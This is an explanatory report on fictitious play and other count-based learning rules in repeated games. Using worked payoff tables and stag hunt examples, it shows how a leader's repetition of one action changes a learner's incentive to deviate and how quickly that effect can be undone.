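# Opponents that learn from action frequencies, and how repeating one action changes their incentive to deviate

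## What does it mean to learn from action frequencies?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation round after round, and each player's outcome depends on what the others do as well. A player who learns from action frequencies predicts an opponent's next move by counting the opponent's past moves. If the opponent chose an action in 70 of the last 100 rounds, the player expects that action with a probability of 70 percent and chooses the response with the best average outcome under that expectation. The standard rule of this kind is fictitious play, which George W. Brown devised around 1950.

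The player who counts is the learner. The leader is a player on the other side who knows how the learner learns and plans with that in mind. (Other authors write "optimizer", "teacher" or "intelligent player" for the leader.)

### The stage game

The stage game is the game, with fixed payoffs, that the two players play in every round. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The leader picks a row, U or D, and the learner picks a column, L, B or R. Each cell shows the leader's payoff first and the learner's second.

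| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **D** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as playing U. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as one half to U and one half to D.

The learner's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff given its belief about the leader. A learner who is certain of U should play L, for a payoff of 10, and one who is certain of D should play R, for 9. Against the coin toss, B is the best reply, with an expected payoff of 7.5 compared with 5.5 for L or R. B is the best reply only when the learner is unsure which action the leader will play.

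In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The only pure-strategy equilibrium of this game is U and L. If the learner plays L, the leader gets 6 from U and 5 from D. If the leader plays U, the learner's highest possible payoff is 10, which it gets from L.

The Stackelberg value is the most the leader could earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy and sticking to it while the learner plays a best reply. If the leader announces D, the learner replies with R and the leader earns 7, compared with 6 in the pure equilibrium. The announcement has to be binding because D and R are not themselves an equilibrium, and a leader facing R would earn 8 by switching to U. The leader can earn far more by announcing a mixture. If it plays U with probability 1/6 and D with probability 5/6, B and R are each worth about 7.83 to the learner, and L is worth only 2.5. If the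 learner breaks the tie by playing B, the leader earns 10 × 1/6 + 15 × 5/6, or about 14.17.

Vundurthy and colleagues use the name Stackelberg only for the pure announcement worth 7, whereas Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, let the leader commit to a mixture. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) also allows mixtures and states that ties are broken in the leader's favor. This report uses the broader sense from here on, so the Stackelberg value of this game is 14.17.

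### Fictitious play, step by step

Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, set the rule out in full. From the learner's side it runs as follows.

1. Before the first round, the learner gives each of the leader's actions a starting count. These can be any numbers from zero up, fractions included, as long as they are not all zero.
2. After every round, the learner adds 1 to the count of the action the leader has just played.
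3. The learner divides each count by the total of all the counts. The resulting shares are its belief about the leader's next action.
4. The learner plays a best reply to that belief.

The learner expects the leader to play action a with probability (s(a) + n(a)) / (S + t), where s(a) is the starting count of a, n(a) is the number of times the leader has played a, S is the sum of the starting counts, and t is the number of rounds so far. Without starting counts, this probability is the empirical frequency of a, which is the share of past rounds in which the leader played it.

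Step 4 can leave a tie. Fudenberg and Kreps require only that the learner have a definite rule for breaking it, which may be random. Other authors specify a rule. A common one is a fixed order, such as choosing the leftmost of the tied columns, while Vundurthy and colleagues choose the tied reply that is best for the leader. The rule matters here because the 14.17 above depends on a tie between B and R.

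For three rounds of the rule in action, take an example from the lecture notes of Ozdaglar (2005), in *Learning in Games*. The stage game has two rows and two columns:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player gets more from D than from U whichever column the other player chooses, so it plays D every time. The column player is the learner and starts with a count of 1 for U and 2.5 for D.

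| Round | Counts of U and D | Belief in D | Expected payoff of L | Expected payoff of R | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 | L |
| 2 | 1 and 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 | R |
| 3 | 1 and 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 | R |

In round 1 the learner already believes D is more likely than not, but it plays L because correctly anticipating U would give it a payoff of 3, and correctly anticipating D only 1. Observing D once is enough to make it switch actions. The learner never uses the row player's payoffs. As Ozdaglar points out, it needs only its own payoffs and some way of forming a belief. It must also observe the row player's action, but if the row player chose that action at random, the learner sees only the action and not the probabilities behind it.

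The starting counts represent the learner's initial beliefs, and their total measures how firmly the learner held them. The survey article *Belief Learning* writes the belief after t rounds as a weighted sum in which the observed frequency has weight t/(t + k) and the initial probability has weight k/(t + k), where k is the total of the starting counts. In the example, k is 3.5, so at the start of round 3, after two observed rounds, the observed frequency has a weight of 2/5.5, a little over a third.

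The learner also doesn't have to remember the individual rounds. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) writes the update as a correction to the previous belief. The belief moves toward the action just observed, covering a fraction of the distance equal to one divided by the new total count. Between rounds 1 and 2 above, the belief in D rises from 0.71 to 0.78, which is 1/4.5 of the distance to certainty.

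### The same rule as a running score

Fictitious play can also be described without probabilities. The learner keeps a score for each reply, which is the total payoff that reply would have earned against all the leader's actions so far. After each round, the learner updates every score by adding that reply's payoff against the leader's latest action. It then plays the reply with the highest score.

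The two forms always pick the same reply. A reply's expected payoff is its score divided by the total count, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which is largest. Starting counts become starting scores, so in the example L begins at 3 (a count of 1 for U, times a payoff of 3) and R at 2.5. Each time the row player chooses D, L gains nothing and R gains 1, so the scores for L and R go from 3 and 2.5 to 3 and 3.5, then to 3 and 4.5.

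Scores are often the easier way to think about a leader who repeats one action, since each repetition adds the same fixed amounts to the same scores. Machine-learning researchers know the rule in this form as empirical risk minimization or Follow-the-Leader, as Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, explain. (The "leader" in that second name is the reply that is ahead on points. It has nothing to do with the leader as a player.)

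### From computing method to model of learning

The score form is also close to the rule's origins. In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Brown (1949) looked for numerical procedures for solving zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. His better-known 1951 paper, *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play*, gave the method its name. In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) analysed the procedure using two running lists of totals. Each step adds the chosen row to one list and the chosen column to the other, and the best entry in each list determines the next choice.

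The textbook chapter *Approximating the Solution* recommends it as a computing method that is simple to program and easy to interrupt, since at any stage it gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game. But the chapter warns that playing this way against a real opponent is not a good idea.

According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, the play is "fictitious" because Brown presented it as a thinking process that a player could go through alone. Fudenberg and Kreps likewise describe the original as a way to compute equilibria, or perhaps as a model of how a player reasons before the game. They then ask how well it describes people who play each other repeatedly and learn from what they see. Much of the later literature, including the work on leaders and learners, treats it as a description of learning through repeated play.

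### What the learner takes for granted

To treat the rule as a model of learning, we need a reason why past frequencies should predict the next move. The usual reason is the assumption that the other player draws every action from the same probability distribution, regardless of what has happened before. The learner does not know this distribution and estimates it from the actions it has observed.

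Under that assumption, Fudenberg and Kreps note, counting matches exactly what a Bayesian would do, which is to start with a probability for every possible distribution and revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The match holds if the initial probabilities belong to the Dirichlet family, because each observation then simply adds to a set of counts. With two actions, a learner that initially regards every distribution as equally likely behaves as if it had a starting count of 1 for each action. After seeing the same action three times in three rounds, it expects that action with probability (1 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 80 percent.

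The assumption also explains why the learner considers only the current round. If its actions can't affect the other player's distribution, and it sees the other player's action whatever it does, it has no reason to give up payoff now for the sake of later rounds.

The assumption that an opponent draws from a fixed distribution is usually false. If both players use fictitious play, each one's action depends on its counts of the other's actions. These counts change every round, so neither player is drawing from a fixed distribution, even though both believe the other is. *Belief Learning* makes the more general point that in most games, a player who optimizes against such a belief will not itself behave as the belief describes. Fudenberg and Kreps ask "why should a player imagine that his rivals are so different from himself?" and do not find a satisfactory answer.

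A leader who plans violates the assumption of a fixed distribution even more thoroughly, by choosing today's action partly for its effect on tomorrow's counts. But the assumption can also fail without any planning. An opponent who strictly alternates between two actions is perfectly predictable, yet a learner who counts actions will keep expecting each one about half the time. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, consider a fixed distribution a reasonable first hypothesis in many situations, but think players might be expected to drop it once a pattern like this becomes clear. A learner in fictitious play can't do this, because the procedure has no step for dropping the hypothesis.

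Treating the other side as a fixed distribution is a fair approximation when thousands of players in each role are matched at random, as Fudenberg and Kreps imagine. The same two people then rarely meet twice, and no one's behaviour has much influence on what future opponents do. The assumption is least plausible when one leader and one learner meet in every round. Fudenberg and Kreps call repeated encounters between myopic players "a fairly unsavory combination".

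### Variants

Several relatives of the rule differ in when the learner counts, which rounds it counts, or how strictly it follows the result.

In **alternating fictitious play**, the learner sees the leader's current action before replying and includes it in the counts. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, shows that this was Brown's own version and that the simultaneous version, which almost everybody now uses, displaced it over the following decades. Vundurthy and colleagues use the alternating version, with the leader moving first in every round. In the three-round example, the learner's responses would come one step earlier, because it would count the first D before replying and so play R from the start.

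A learner that uses **recency-weighted counts** multiplies all its old counts by a number between 0 and 1 before adding the latest observation, so older rounds gradually count for less. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2008) studies a rule of this type called weighted fictitious play. A multiplier of 1 gives the ordinary rule, while 0 gives a learner who expects the other player to repeat its last action, an idea that goes back to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838.

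A learner with finite memory counts only the last m rounds and gives them equal weight. Each new round replaces the oldest one, so the learner has to keep track of which action will be dropped next.

A learner using a **smooth best reply** plays every reply with some probability, and better replies with higher probability. An exact best reply puts all the probability on the best action, so a tiny change in belief can switch the learner to a different one. In the logit form, which Fudenberg and Takahashi give as an example, the probability of a reply is proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff), where β is positive and a larger β makes the learner favor better replies more strongly. In round 1 of the example, L was worth 0.86 and R 0.71, so the learner would play L about 54 percent of the time with β at 1 and about 95 percent with β at 20. One interpretation is that small random shocks,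 which only the learner can see, shift its payoffs from round to round.

Most of these rules belong to a wider class called count-based learners. Ahmadi and colleagues define a count-based learner as one whose behaviour depends only on how often the other player has used each action, over all rounds or over the last m rounds. The learner may respond to those counts with a single action or a mixture of actions. It need not play a best reply, or even treat the counts as probabilities. For example, a learner would qualify if it treated every action seen in at least one percent of rounds as equally likely.

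The definition excludes any effect of order within the rounds that count. A learner with full memory behaves the same after U, U, D, D as after D, D, U, U. Recency weighting doesn't meet the definition because it makes order matter. If each round counts half as much as the next and there are no starting counts, the learner expects D with probability 80 percent after the first sequence and 20 percent after the second.

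## How does repeating one action change the opponent's incentive to deviate?

Each time the leader repeats an action, replies with high payoffs against that action become more attractive to the learner relative to those with low payoffs. Repetition therefore reduces the learner's incentive to deviate if it is already playing its best reply to that action, and enough repetition will make it switch if it is playing anything worse.

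### The incentive as a weighted sum

Suppose the leader wants the learner to keep playing one reply, the target reply. The learner's incentive to deviate to another reply is that reply's expected payoff minus the target's, given the learner's current belief. The learner abandons the target once this incentive is positive for any other reply.

Write q(a) for the probability with which the learner expects action a, and u(a, r) for the learner's payoff when the leader plays a and the learner replies with r. The expected payoff of r is the sum of q(a) × u(a, r) over all the leader's actions. Subtracting the same sum for the target gives:

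incentive to deviate to r = sum over all a of q(a) × [u(a, r) − u(a, target)]

The term in square brackets, the coefficient of action a, is the learner's payoff from r minus its payoff from the target when the leader plays a. The coefficients come from the stage game and stay the same in every round, while the leader's behaviour changes the weights. Vundurthy and colleagues use this sum as a constraint that the leader must keep at or below zero for every alternative to keep the learner playing the target.

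Each time the leader plays a, the difference between the running scores of r and the target changes by the coefficient of a. The incentive is this difference divided by the total count, so the two have the same sign.

Suppose the leader repeats one action, c. If the target is the learner's strict best reply to c, every alternative has a lower payoff than the target against c, so every coefficient of c is negative. Each repetition adds to the target's lead over every other reply. If some alternative has a higher payoff than the target against c, its coefficient is positive. That alternative gains on the target by the same amount every round, and since the target's lead is finite, the learner eventually leaves the target.

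A coefficient can also be zero, and then repetition doesn't change the score difference. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) construct games in which most coefficients are zero. In their six-by-six example, repeating the sixth column adds 3 points per round to the first row, 4 to the fifth, and nothing to the other four. The fifth row therefore gains one point per round on the first, and the score differences among the other four rows don't change.

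The score difference changes by the same amount each time c is repeated, but the incentive does not, because it is an average over a growing number of rounds. Each round of c moves the incentive part of the way to c's coefficient, and never past it. The fraction of the distance covered is the same as for the belief, and it shrinks every round. If the incentive starts at −5 and c's coefficient is −1, repeating c raises the incentive toward −1, even though the target's lead in points grows every round. The learner still has no reason to switch, because the incentive stays below zero.

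### The two-row game from the learner's side

In the two-row game of Vundurthy and colleagues, the learner's payoffs from L, B and R are 10, 7 and 2 when the leader plays U, and 1, 8 and 9 when the leader plays D. With B as the target, the coefficients are:

| Leader's action | L instead of B | R instead of B |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | +3 | −5 |
| **D** | −7 | +1 |

Suppose the learner starts with no counts and the leader plays U seven times. The scores are then 70 for L, 49 for B and 14 for R, so the learner plays L. The leader then plays only D, and each play adds 1 to the score for L, 8 to B and 9 to R.

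| Number of D's | Score of L | Score of B | Score of R | Share of U | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 49 | 14 | 100% | L |
| 2 | 72 | 65 | 32 | 78% | L |
| 3 | 73 | 73 | 41 | 70% | L and B |
| 4 | 74 | 81 | 50 | 64% | B |
| 20 | 90 | 209 | 194 | 26% | B |
| 35 | 105 | 329 | 329 | 16.7% | B and R |
| 36 | 106 | 337 | 338 | 16.3% | R |
| 100 | 170 | 849 | 914 | 6.5% | R |

B ties with L at the third D and moves ahead at the fourth. R ties with B at the 35th D and moves ahead at the 36th. If ties are broken in the leader's favor and the current action is already counted, as in Vundurthy and colleagues' version, the learner plays B from the third D through the 35th, a total of 33 rounds. R also ties with L at the seventh D, but this doesn't affect play because B is well ahead of both by then.

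The learner switches from L to B quickly, but takes much longer to switch from B to R. L starts 21 points ahead of B, and each D cuts that lead by 7. R starts 35 points behind B and gains only 1 point on it with each D, because the learner earns almost as much from B as from R when the leader plays D.

The same turning points can be written in terms of p, the share of U in the record. The incentive to move from B to L is 3p − 7(1 − p), or 10p − 7, which is positive when p is above 70 percent. The incentive to move from B to R is −5p + (1 − p), or 1 − 6p, which is positive when p is below one sixth. These thresholds are the same however long the record is, so after 70 U's instead of seven, the ties would come with the 30th and the 350th D.

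Repeating U makes L more attractive to the learner, and repeating D makes R more attractive. Because L is the strict best reply to U and R is the strict best reply to D, the leader can keep the learner at either one by repeating the corresponding action. B, the column with the leader's two highest payoffs, is not the best reply to either action. Repeating D can bring the learner to B, but the learner moves on to R if the leader continues, so the leader has to keep playing both actions to keep the learner at B.

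### The path of a belief under repetition

The learner went from L to B to R, and any learner that plays a best reply to its counts will likewise never return to a reply it has left while the leader repeats one action. The repetition moves the score difference between any two replies steadily in one direction, so one can overtake the other only once. The overtaking reply must gain more per round, so every switch takes the learner to a reply with a higher payoff against the repeated action, as in the sequence 1, 8, 9 above. A learner with n replies can therefore switch at most n − 1 times.

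If the leader has three actions, the learner's belief can also be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each action. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) divides such a space into regions, each containing the beliefs for which one reply is best. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. Where two regions meet, the learner is indifferent between the two replies. In the continuous-time model of *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007), each player's point moves straight toward the corner for the action that player is currently choosing, until one of the points reaches a line of indifference and the other player switches actions.

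A leader that repeats one action pulls the learner's belief in a straight line toward a corner. Each region is convex, so if the belief starts in the target's region and the corner is also in that region, the belief stays there and the learner never deviates. If the corner is in another region, the belief must cross at least one boundary. The line passes through any region in a single stretch, so the learner can't return to a reply it has left.

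When play happens in separate rounds, the belief moves along the line in jumps rather than continuously, and early jumps can be large enough to skip a region. In the two-row game, suppose the learner starts with a count of 0.1 for U and nothing else. One D lowers the share of U from 100 percent to 9 percent, and the learner switches directly from L to R.

### A published lemma that is half right

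Lemma 2 in Vundurthy and colleagues' paper covers repetition in games with one leader and any number of learners. When the leader repeats an action, the learners are in effect playing a smaller game among themselves. The lemma applies when this smaller game has no ties in payoffs and exactly one pure equilibrium, which is the target. According to the lemma, raising the probability of any other action in the leader's mixture increases the learners' incentive to deviate from the target, while the probability of the repeated action is "inversely proportional to their incentive to deviate". The wording is the same in the version published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in January 2024.

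The proof uses the sign of each coefficient, which shows whether an action by the leader raises (positive) or lowers (negative) a learner's incentive to deviate. At the equilibrium of the smaller game, each learner plays its best reply to the repeated action and to the other learners' target replies. Without ties, every alternative gives a strictly lower payoff, so the repeated action has only negative coefficients. The target need not be an equilibrium for the leader's other actions, so some of their coefficients can be positive.

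This establishes the lemma's claim about the repeated action, if we read that claim in terms of scores. Each repetition lowers the score of every alternative relative to the target, and repetition alone can't turn a negative incentive positive. But the lemma's claim about the other actions doesn't follow, because the proof shows only that they can have positive coefficients, while the lemma requires them to raise the incentive in every case.

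Their own Example 2 shows the difference. The leader chooses A, B or C. One learner picks a row (U, M or D) and the other a column (L, N or R), and these letters have nothing to do with those in the two-row game. The leader repeats C to hold the learners at U and R. If the leader plays A while the column learner plays R, the row learner gets 8 from U, 7 from M and 9 from D, so A has a coefficient of −1 for M and +1 for D. The payoff tables in the copy that Vundurthy and colleagues posted online give the rest in the same way, with the other learner always at its target reply:

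| Deviation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row learner to M | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Row learner to D | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| Column learner to L | −1 | −7 | −2 |
| Column learner to N | +1 | −6 | −1 |

Every entry for C is negative, as the proof requires. The entries for A have mixed signs. A round of A makes D more attractive and M less attractive to the row learner, and N more attractive and L less attractive to the column learner.

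A defender of the lemma could reply that probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of A means lowering that of another action. If A replaces C, the difference between their coefficients determines how each incentive changes. The incentive to play M then stays the same and the other three incentives rise, so on this reading A is not a counterexample.

B is a counterexample under either interpretation. Its coefficients for the column learner are −7 and −6, compared with −2 and −1 for C. Shifting ten percentage points from C to B lowers both of the column learner's incentives to deviate by 0.5, although it raises both of the row learner's. In the paper's Example 3, the leader repeats A to hold the target, but B's coefficients are lower than A's for three of the four deviations. After seven rounds of A, the leader switches to a repeating cycle of one B and six C's, and the learners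 still do not deviate.

With a single learner and only two leader actions, the lemma is correct for any deviation that could tempt the learner. The repeated action has a negative coefficient for that deviation, so the other action's coefficient must be positive for the incentive to rise above zero. The lemma can fail with a third action, because two actions can then each make a different deviation attractive, and one of them can offset the other.

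The error matters for a later step in the paper. To prove that a certain schedule of actions keeps the learners at the target, Vundurthy and colleagues replace the constraints on incentives with conditions on shares. The repeated action must have at least its planned share so far, and every other action at most its planned share. These conditions don't always prevent deviation. Suppose that for some deviation A has a coefficient of +4, B −4 and the repeated action C −1, and the plan is to play A and B 40 percent of the time each and C 20 percent. The incentive to deviate under the planned shares is −0.2, so the target holds. But if the leader has so far played C 75 percent of the time, A 25 percent and B not at all, all the conditions on shares hold, yet the incentive is +0.25 and the learner deviates, because B hasn't yet been played to offset A. This problem doesn't affect Example 2, where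 the proposed schedule keeps all four incentives negative.

The opponent's incentive to deviate is linear in the share of the repeated action, so "inversely proportional" is also incorrect. While the leader repeats an action, the rest of the record keeps its old proportions. Let m be the incentive based on the rest of the record alone, k the coefficient of the repeated action and f the share of that action in the whole record. The incentive is then m + f × (k − m), which runs from m when f is 0 to k when f is 1. If the incentive were inversely proportional to f, doubling f would halve the incentive but it would never reach zero, so repetition could never stop a learner from deviating.

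In the two-row game with R as the target, the learner's incentive to play B instead is 5 − 6f, where f is the share of D in the record. Doubling f from 40 to 80 percent reduces the incentive from 2.6 to 0.2. If the incentive were inversely proportional to f, it would fall only to 1.3. The actual incentive reaches zero when f is five sixths and −1 when f is 100 percent.

### Learners for whom the result changes

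The argument so far assumes a learner that remembers every round equally and always plays the reply with the highest expected payoff.

If the learner uses a smooth best reply, repetition changes the expected payoffs in the same way, but the learner never stops playing the other replies entirely. In the logit form, the odds of playing an alternative rather than the target are exp(β × incentive). If the leader in the two-row game always plays D, the incentive to play B instead of R settles at −1. With β = 1, the learner then keeps playing B about 27 percent of the time.

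The result still holds if the learner gives recent actions more weight. The learner shrinks the old score difference before adding the new coefficient, so if both are negative, the total is negative too.

A learner with a finite memory can deviate from an action just after the leader plays something to which that action is the strict best reply. In the limited-memory rule that Ahmadi and colleagues study, every new round adds one coefficient and removes the oldest. Take the column learner of Example 2, with a memory of ten rounds, and assume that the row learner stays at U. If the leader's last ten actions were B twice and then A eight times, N is 4 points behind R. The leader now plays C, to which R is the strict best reply. This lowers N's score relative to R by 1, but it also removes from memory a B that had lowered it by 6. N is now ahead by 1, so the learner deviates. If the leader keeps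 repeating C, R is ahead again after the sixth C.

The formula also holds only if the learner judges replies by their average payoff. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, study learners that form beliefs by counting but judge replies by another measure, such as one that penalizes risk. For these learners, the incentive to deviate is no longer a sum weighted by the action frequencies.

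One example uses a learner that subtracts a penalty from the average payoff, equal to five times the average squared shortfall below that average. The following payoffs fit the example. A risky reply pays 1 if the leader plays X and 0 if it plays Y, while a safer reply pays 0.22 against X and 0.02 against Y. As the share of X rises, a learner that considers only the average switches from the safer reply to the risky one at 2.5 percent and stays there. The learner with the penalty switches to the risky reply at about 3 percent, back to the safer one at about 17 percent, and to the risky one again at about 80 percent. The penalty causes the extra switches because it is small when the learner is nearly sure of either action and large in between.

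The entrenchment result does not hold for this learner. When X makes up 10 percent of the record, the learner plays the risky reply, which is also its best reply to X. Repeating X should entrench that reply, but the learner stops playing it once the share of X reaches 17 percent and returns to it only at 80 percent.

Liang and colleagues show that many common risk measures still produce a single switch in games with two actions per player, though at a different share. One is the entropic risk measure, which uses an exponential function to give bad outcomes extra weight. With its risk parameter at 5, a learner facing the payoffs above would switch once, when X reached about 23 percent.

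Other measures leave the learner indifferent over a range of beliefs. Suppose one reply pays 1 against X and 0 against Y, the other pays the reverse, and the learner judges each by the average of its worst quarter of outcomes. If the learner expects X between 25 and 75 percent of the time, that average is zero for both replies. While its belief stays in this range, repeating X doesn't make the learner prefer either reply, and the tie-breaking rule alone decides what it plays.

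## How many repetitions does it take, and can the effect be undone?

If the learner weighs all past rounds equally, the number of repetitions needed to change its reply grows with the length of the past, but if it forgets old rounds, that number stops growing at some point. The stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation, shows how large the difference can be. Two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag yields 4 if both do it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3.

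Suppose the leader has hunted hare ten times and the learner, which has no starting counts, replies with hare. The leader now hunts stag every round until the learner joins in, and earns nothing in the meantime. If the learner expects stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p to it and hunting hare is worth 3, so it switches when p reaches 75 percent, assuming it breaks ties in favor of stag. Each time the leader hunts stag, the learner's score for stag rises by 1 point relative to its score for hare, and each time the leader hunts hare, it falls by 3.

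### Equal weight on every round

For a learner with full memory, the number of repetitions needed is the score gap divided by the gain per repetition, rounded up. After ten plays of hare, the stag reply is 30 points behind. It gains 1 point with each play of stag, so the learner switches after 30 plays of stag.

Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *From First-Order to Second-Order Rationality*, call this number the catch-up time and use it to speed up fictitious play as a computing method. Their program calculates when the next reply will overtake the current one and skips to that round instead of simulating every round in between. In their experiments with random zero-sum games, the number of ordinary rounds covered was roughly the square of the number of jumps, so the stretches between switches became longer as the record grew.

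The same number can be written in terms of shares. If the record has N rounds, the repeated action has a share f of them, and the learner switches at a share s, the leader needs

N × (s − f) / (1 − s)

repetitions, rounded up. In the stag hunt this is 10 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 30. The formula is proportional to N, so 100 hares would take 300 stags to overcome, and 1,000 hares would take 3,000. It also rises steeply as s approaches 1. If hunting hare paid 3.9 instead of 3, the learner would have to expect stag 97.5 percent of the time, and ten hares would take 390 stags to overcome.

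Each further stag also moves the belief less than the one before. The first raises it from 0 to 9.1 percent, the tenth from 47.4 to 50 percent, and the thirtieth from 74.4 to 75 percent. The belief has less distance left to reach 100 percent, and each round covers a smaller fraction of that distance as the record grows. After 1,000 rounds, no single action can move the belief by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011), in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, explain that the learner adapts slowly when the other player changes strategy because it assumes that player's actions come from a fixed distribution.

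### Learners that forget

A learner that remembers only the last m rounds switches once stags fill enough of its memory. If the memory is full of hares, this takes s × m stags, rounded up. With a ten-round memory, that is 7.5, so the learner switches after 8 stags, even if it has seen a thousand hares. Forgetting reduces the number of stags needed by less when the memory is longer. After ten hares, a learner with a 20-round memory needs 15 stags. One with a memory of 40 rounds or more needs 30, the same as with full memory, because it hasn't forgotten any of the hares by then.

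This kind of memory goes back to Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). In *Learning with Recency Bias* (2013), Fudenberg and Levine study learners that forget at random instead. In the simplest version, each new observation replaces a randomly chosen old one. Such a learner with ten memories, all of hares, needs about 14 stags on average, because a new stag often replaces an earlier stag.

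Recency-weighted counts make old rounds fade exponentially. If the multiplier is d and the learner starts out certain of hare, its belief in hare after n stags is d to the power n. With d at 0.8, this is 26 percent after six stags and 21 percent after seven, so the learner switches after 7. For a starting belief f and a threshold s, the number is

ln((1 − s) / (1 − f)) / ln d

rounded up. The length of the past does not appear in this formula.

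A learner that starts out certain of hare is equivalent to one that has seen hares forever. If the learner has seen only the ten hares, their combined weight is slightly smaller and 6 stags are enough. After thirteen or more hares, it always takes 7 stags.

But forgetting doesn't always make the learner quicker to change. When d is 0.99, a learner that starts out certain its opponent will play hare needs to see 138 stags, while a learner with full memory that has seen only ten hares needs 30. An endless past has a total weight of 1/(1 − d), which equals 5 rounds when d is 0.8 and 100 rounds when d is 0.99.

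Fudenberg and Levine also show that random forgetting and fading weights lead to nearly the same beliefs when the memory is large and each new observation's share of it equals the weight the fading rule gives a new observation.

All these learners forget at a fixed rate. Smyrnakis and Leslie propose a learner that adjusts d after each action, lowering it if a smaller d would have predicted that action better. A run of stags after many hares therefore makes it forget the hares faster. They also cite work showing that after an abrupt change it is best to discard the old estimate and start again. A learner that recognized the change at once and did this would need only one stag.

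People may do something similar, but it is hard to say when. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, imagine a driver on a deserted road who meets one car after another on the wrong side. They find no obvious answer to how many cars it would take to convince the driver that everyone everywhere had switched sides. The driver might first suspect that something was odd about this road, or turn on the radio to find out, and the formulas above don't allow for either response.

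### A gradual change

If the learner uses a smooth best reply, its probability of hunting stag changes gradually rather than jumping in one round. In the logit form, this probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (4p − 3))). The table shows it for a learner with full memory and β at 5.

| Stags after ten hares | Belief in stag | Probability of hunting stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.7% |
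| 20 | 67% | 16% |
| 30 | 75% | 50% |
| 40 | 80% | 73% |
| 100 | 91% | 96% |

After 30 plays of stag, an exact best replier would switch to stag, but this learner hunts stag only 50 percent of the time. It takes 62 plays to raise that to 90 percent, and no number of plays can raise it above 99.3 percent.

### Undoing the lesson

After the learner has switched to hunting stag, the leader can make it switch back by hunting hare. The next table shows how many times the leader must hunt hare to do this, first if it stops hunting stag as soon as the learner has switched, and then if it stops after hunting stag 100 times in a row. The learner with fading weights starts out certain that the leader will hunt hare.

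| Learner | Stags needed after ten hares | Hares needed right after the switch | Hares needed after 100 stags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 30 | 1 | 24 |
| Last ten rounds | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Weights fading by 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

If the opponent remembers every round, the two replies are level after the leader's 30th stag, and a single hare then puts the stag reply 3 points behind again. The leader can guard against this by continuing to hunt stag, since three extra stags offset one hare. After 100 stags the stag reply is 70 points ahead, and it takes 24 hares to put it behind.

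Playing stag more times gives far less protection when the learner's weights on past actions fade. Right after the switch, one hare lowers the learner's belief in stag from 79 to 63 percent. Even if the learner is certain of stag, two hares lower its belief to 64 percent.

The learner with a ten-round memory tolerates two hares because it forgets the oldest rounds first. After eight stags, its memory still holds two of the original hares, and the first two new hares replace those. The third replaces a stag, which leaves seven stags out of ten. The leader then needs 8 more stags to win the learner back, because the first seven only replace older stags. Against a learner with full memory, the leader would need 3 stags after its single hare, and against one with fading weights it would need 2.

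The smooth learner changes gradually, so there is no switch to reverse, but the imbalance between the effects of stag and hare is similar. After 30 plays of stag, one more raises its probability of hunting stag from 50 to 53 percent, while one play of hare lowers it from 50 to 41 percent.

Part of the difference between 30 stags and one hare comes from the starting point. The stags are played from a 30-point deficit, while the hare is played when the replies are level. A fairer comparison starts with records of equal length. A learner with full memory needs 30 stags to switch after a record of ten hares, but only 4 hares to switch after a record of ten stags.

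The rest of the asymmetry comes from the payoffs. A learner that wrongly expects stag loses 3 by hunting alone, while one that wrongly expects hare misses out on only 1. It therefore hunts stag only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other player will too. If the payoff for hunting hare were 1, the asymmetry would reverse. After ten hares, four stags would be enough to make the learner switch to stag, and three more hares would make it switch back.

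Hare is the risk-dominant choice here. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) explains that the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that learning leads to it from a wider range of starting beliefs.

### Which partners can be won back

A fictitious-play learner in the stag hunt will always return to hunting stag if its partner keeps hunting stag, although this may take a long time. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves a general version for games in which both players receive the same payoff. Its Proposition 4.6 states that if one player commits to a single action forever, that player's long-run average payoff against a fictitious-play partner does not depend on earlier play.

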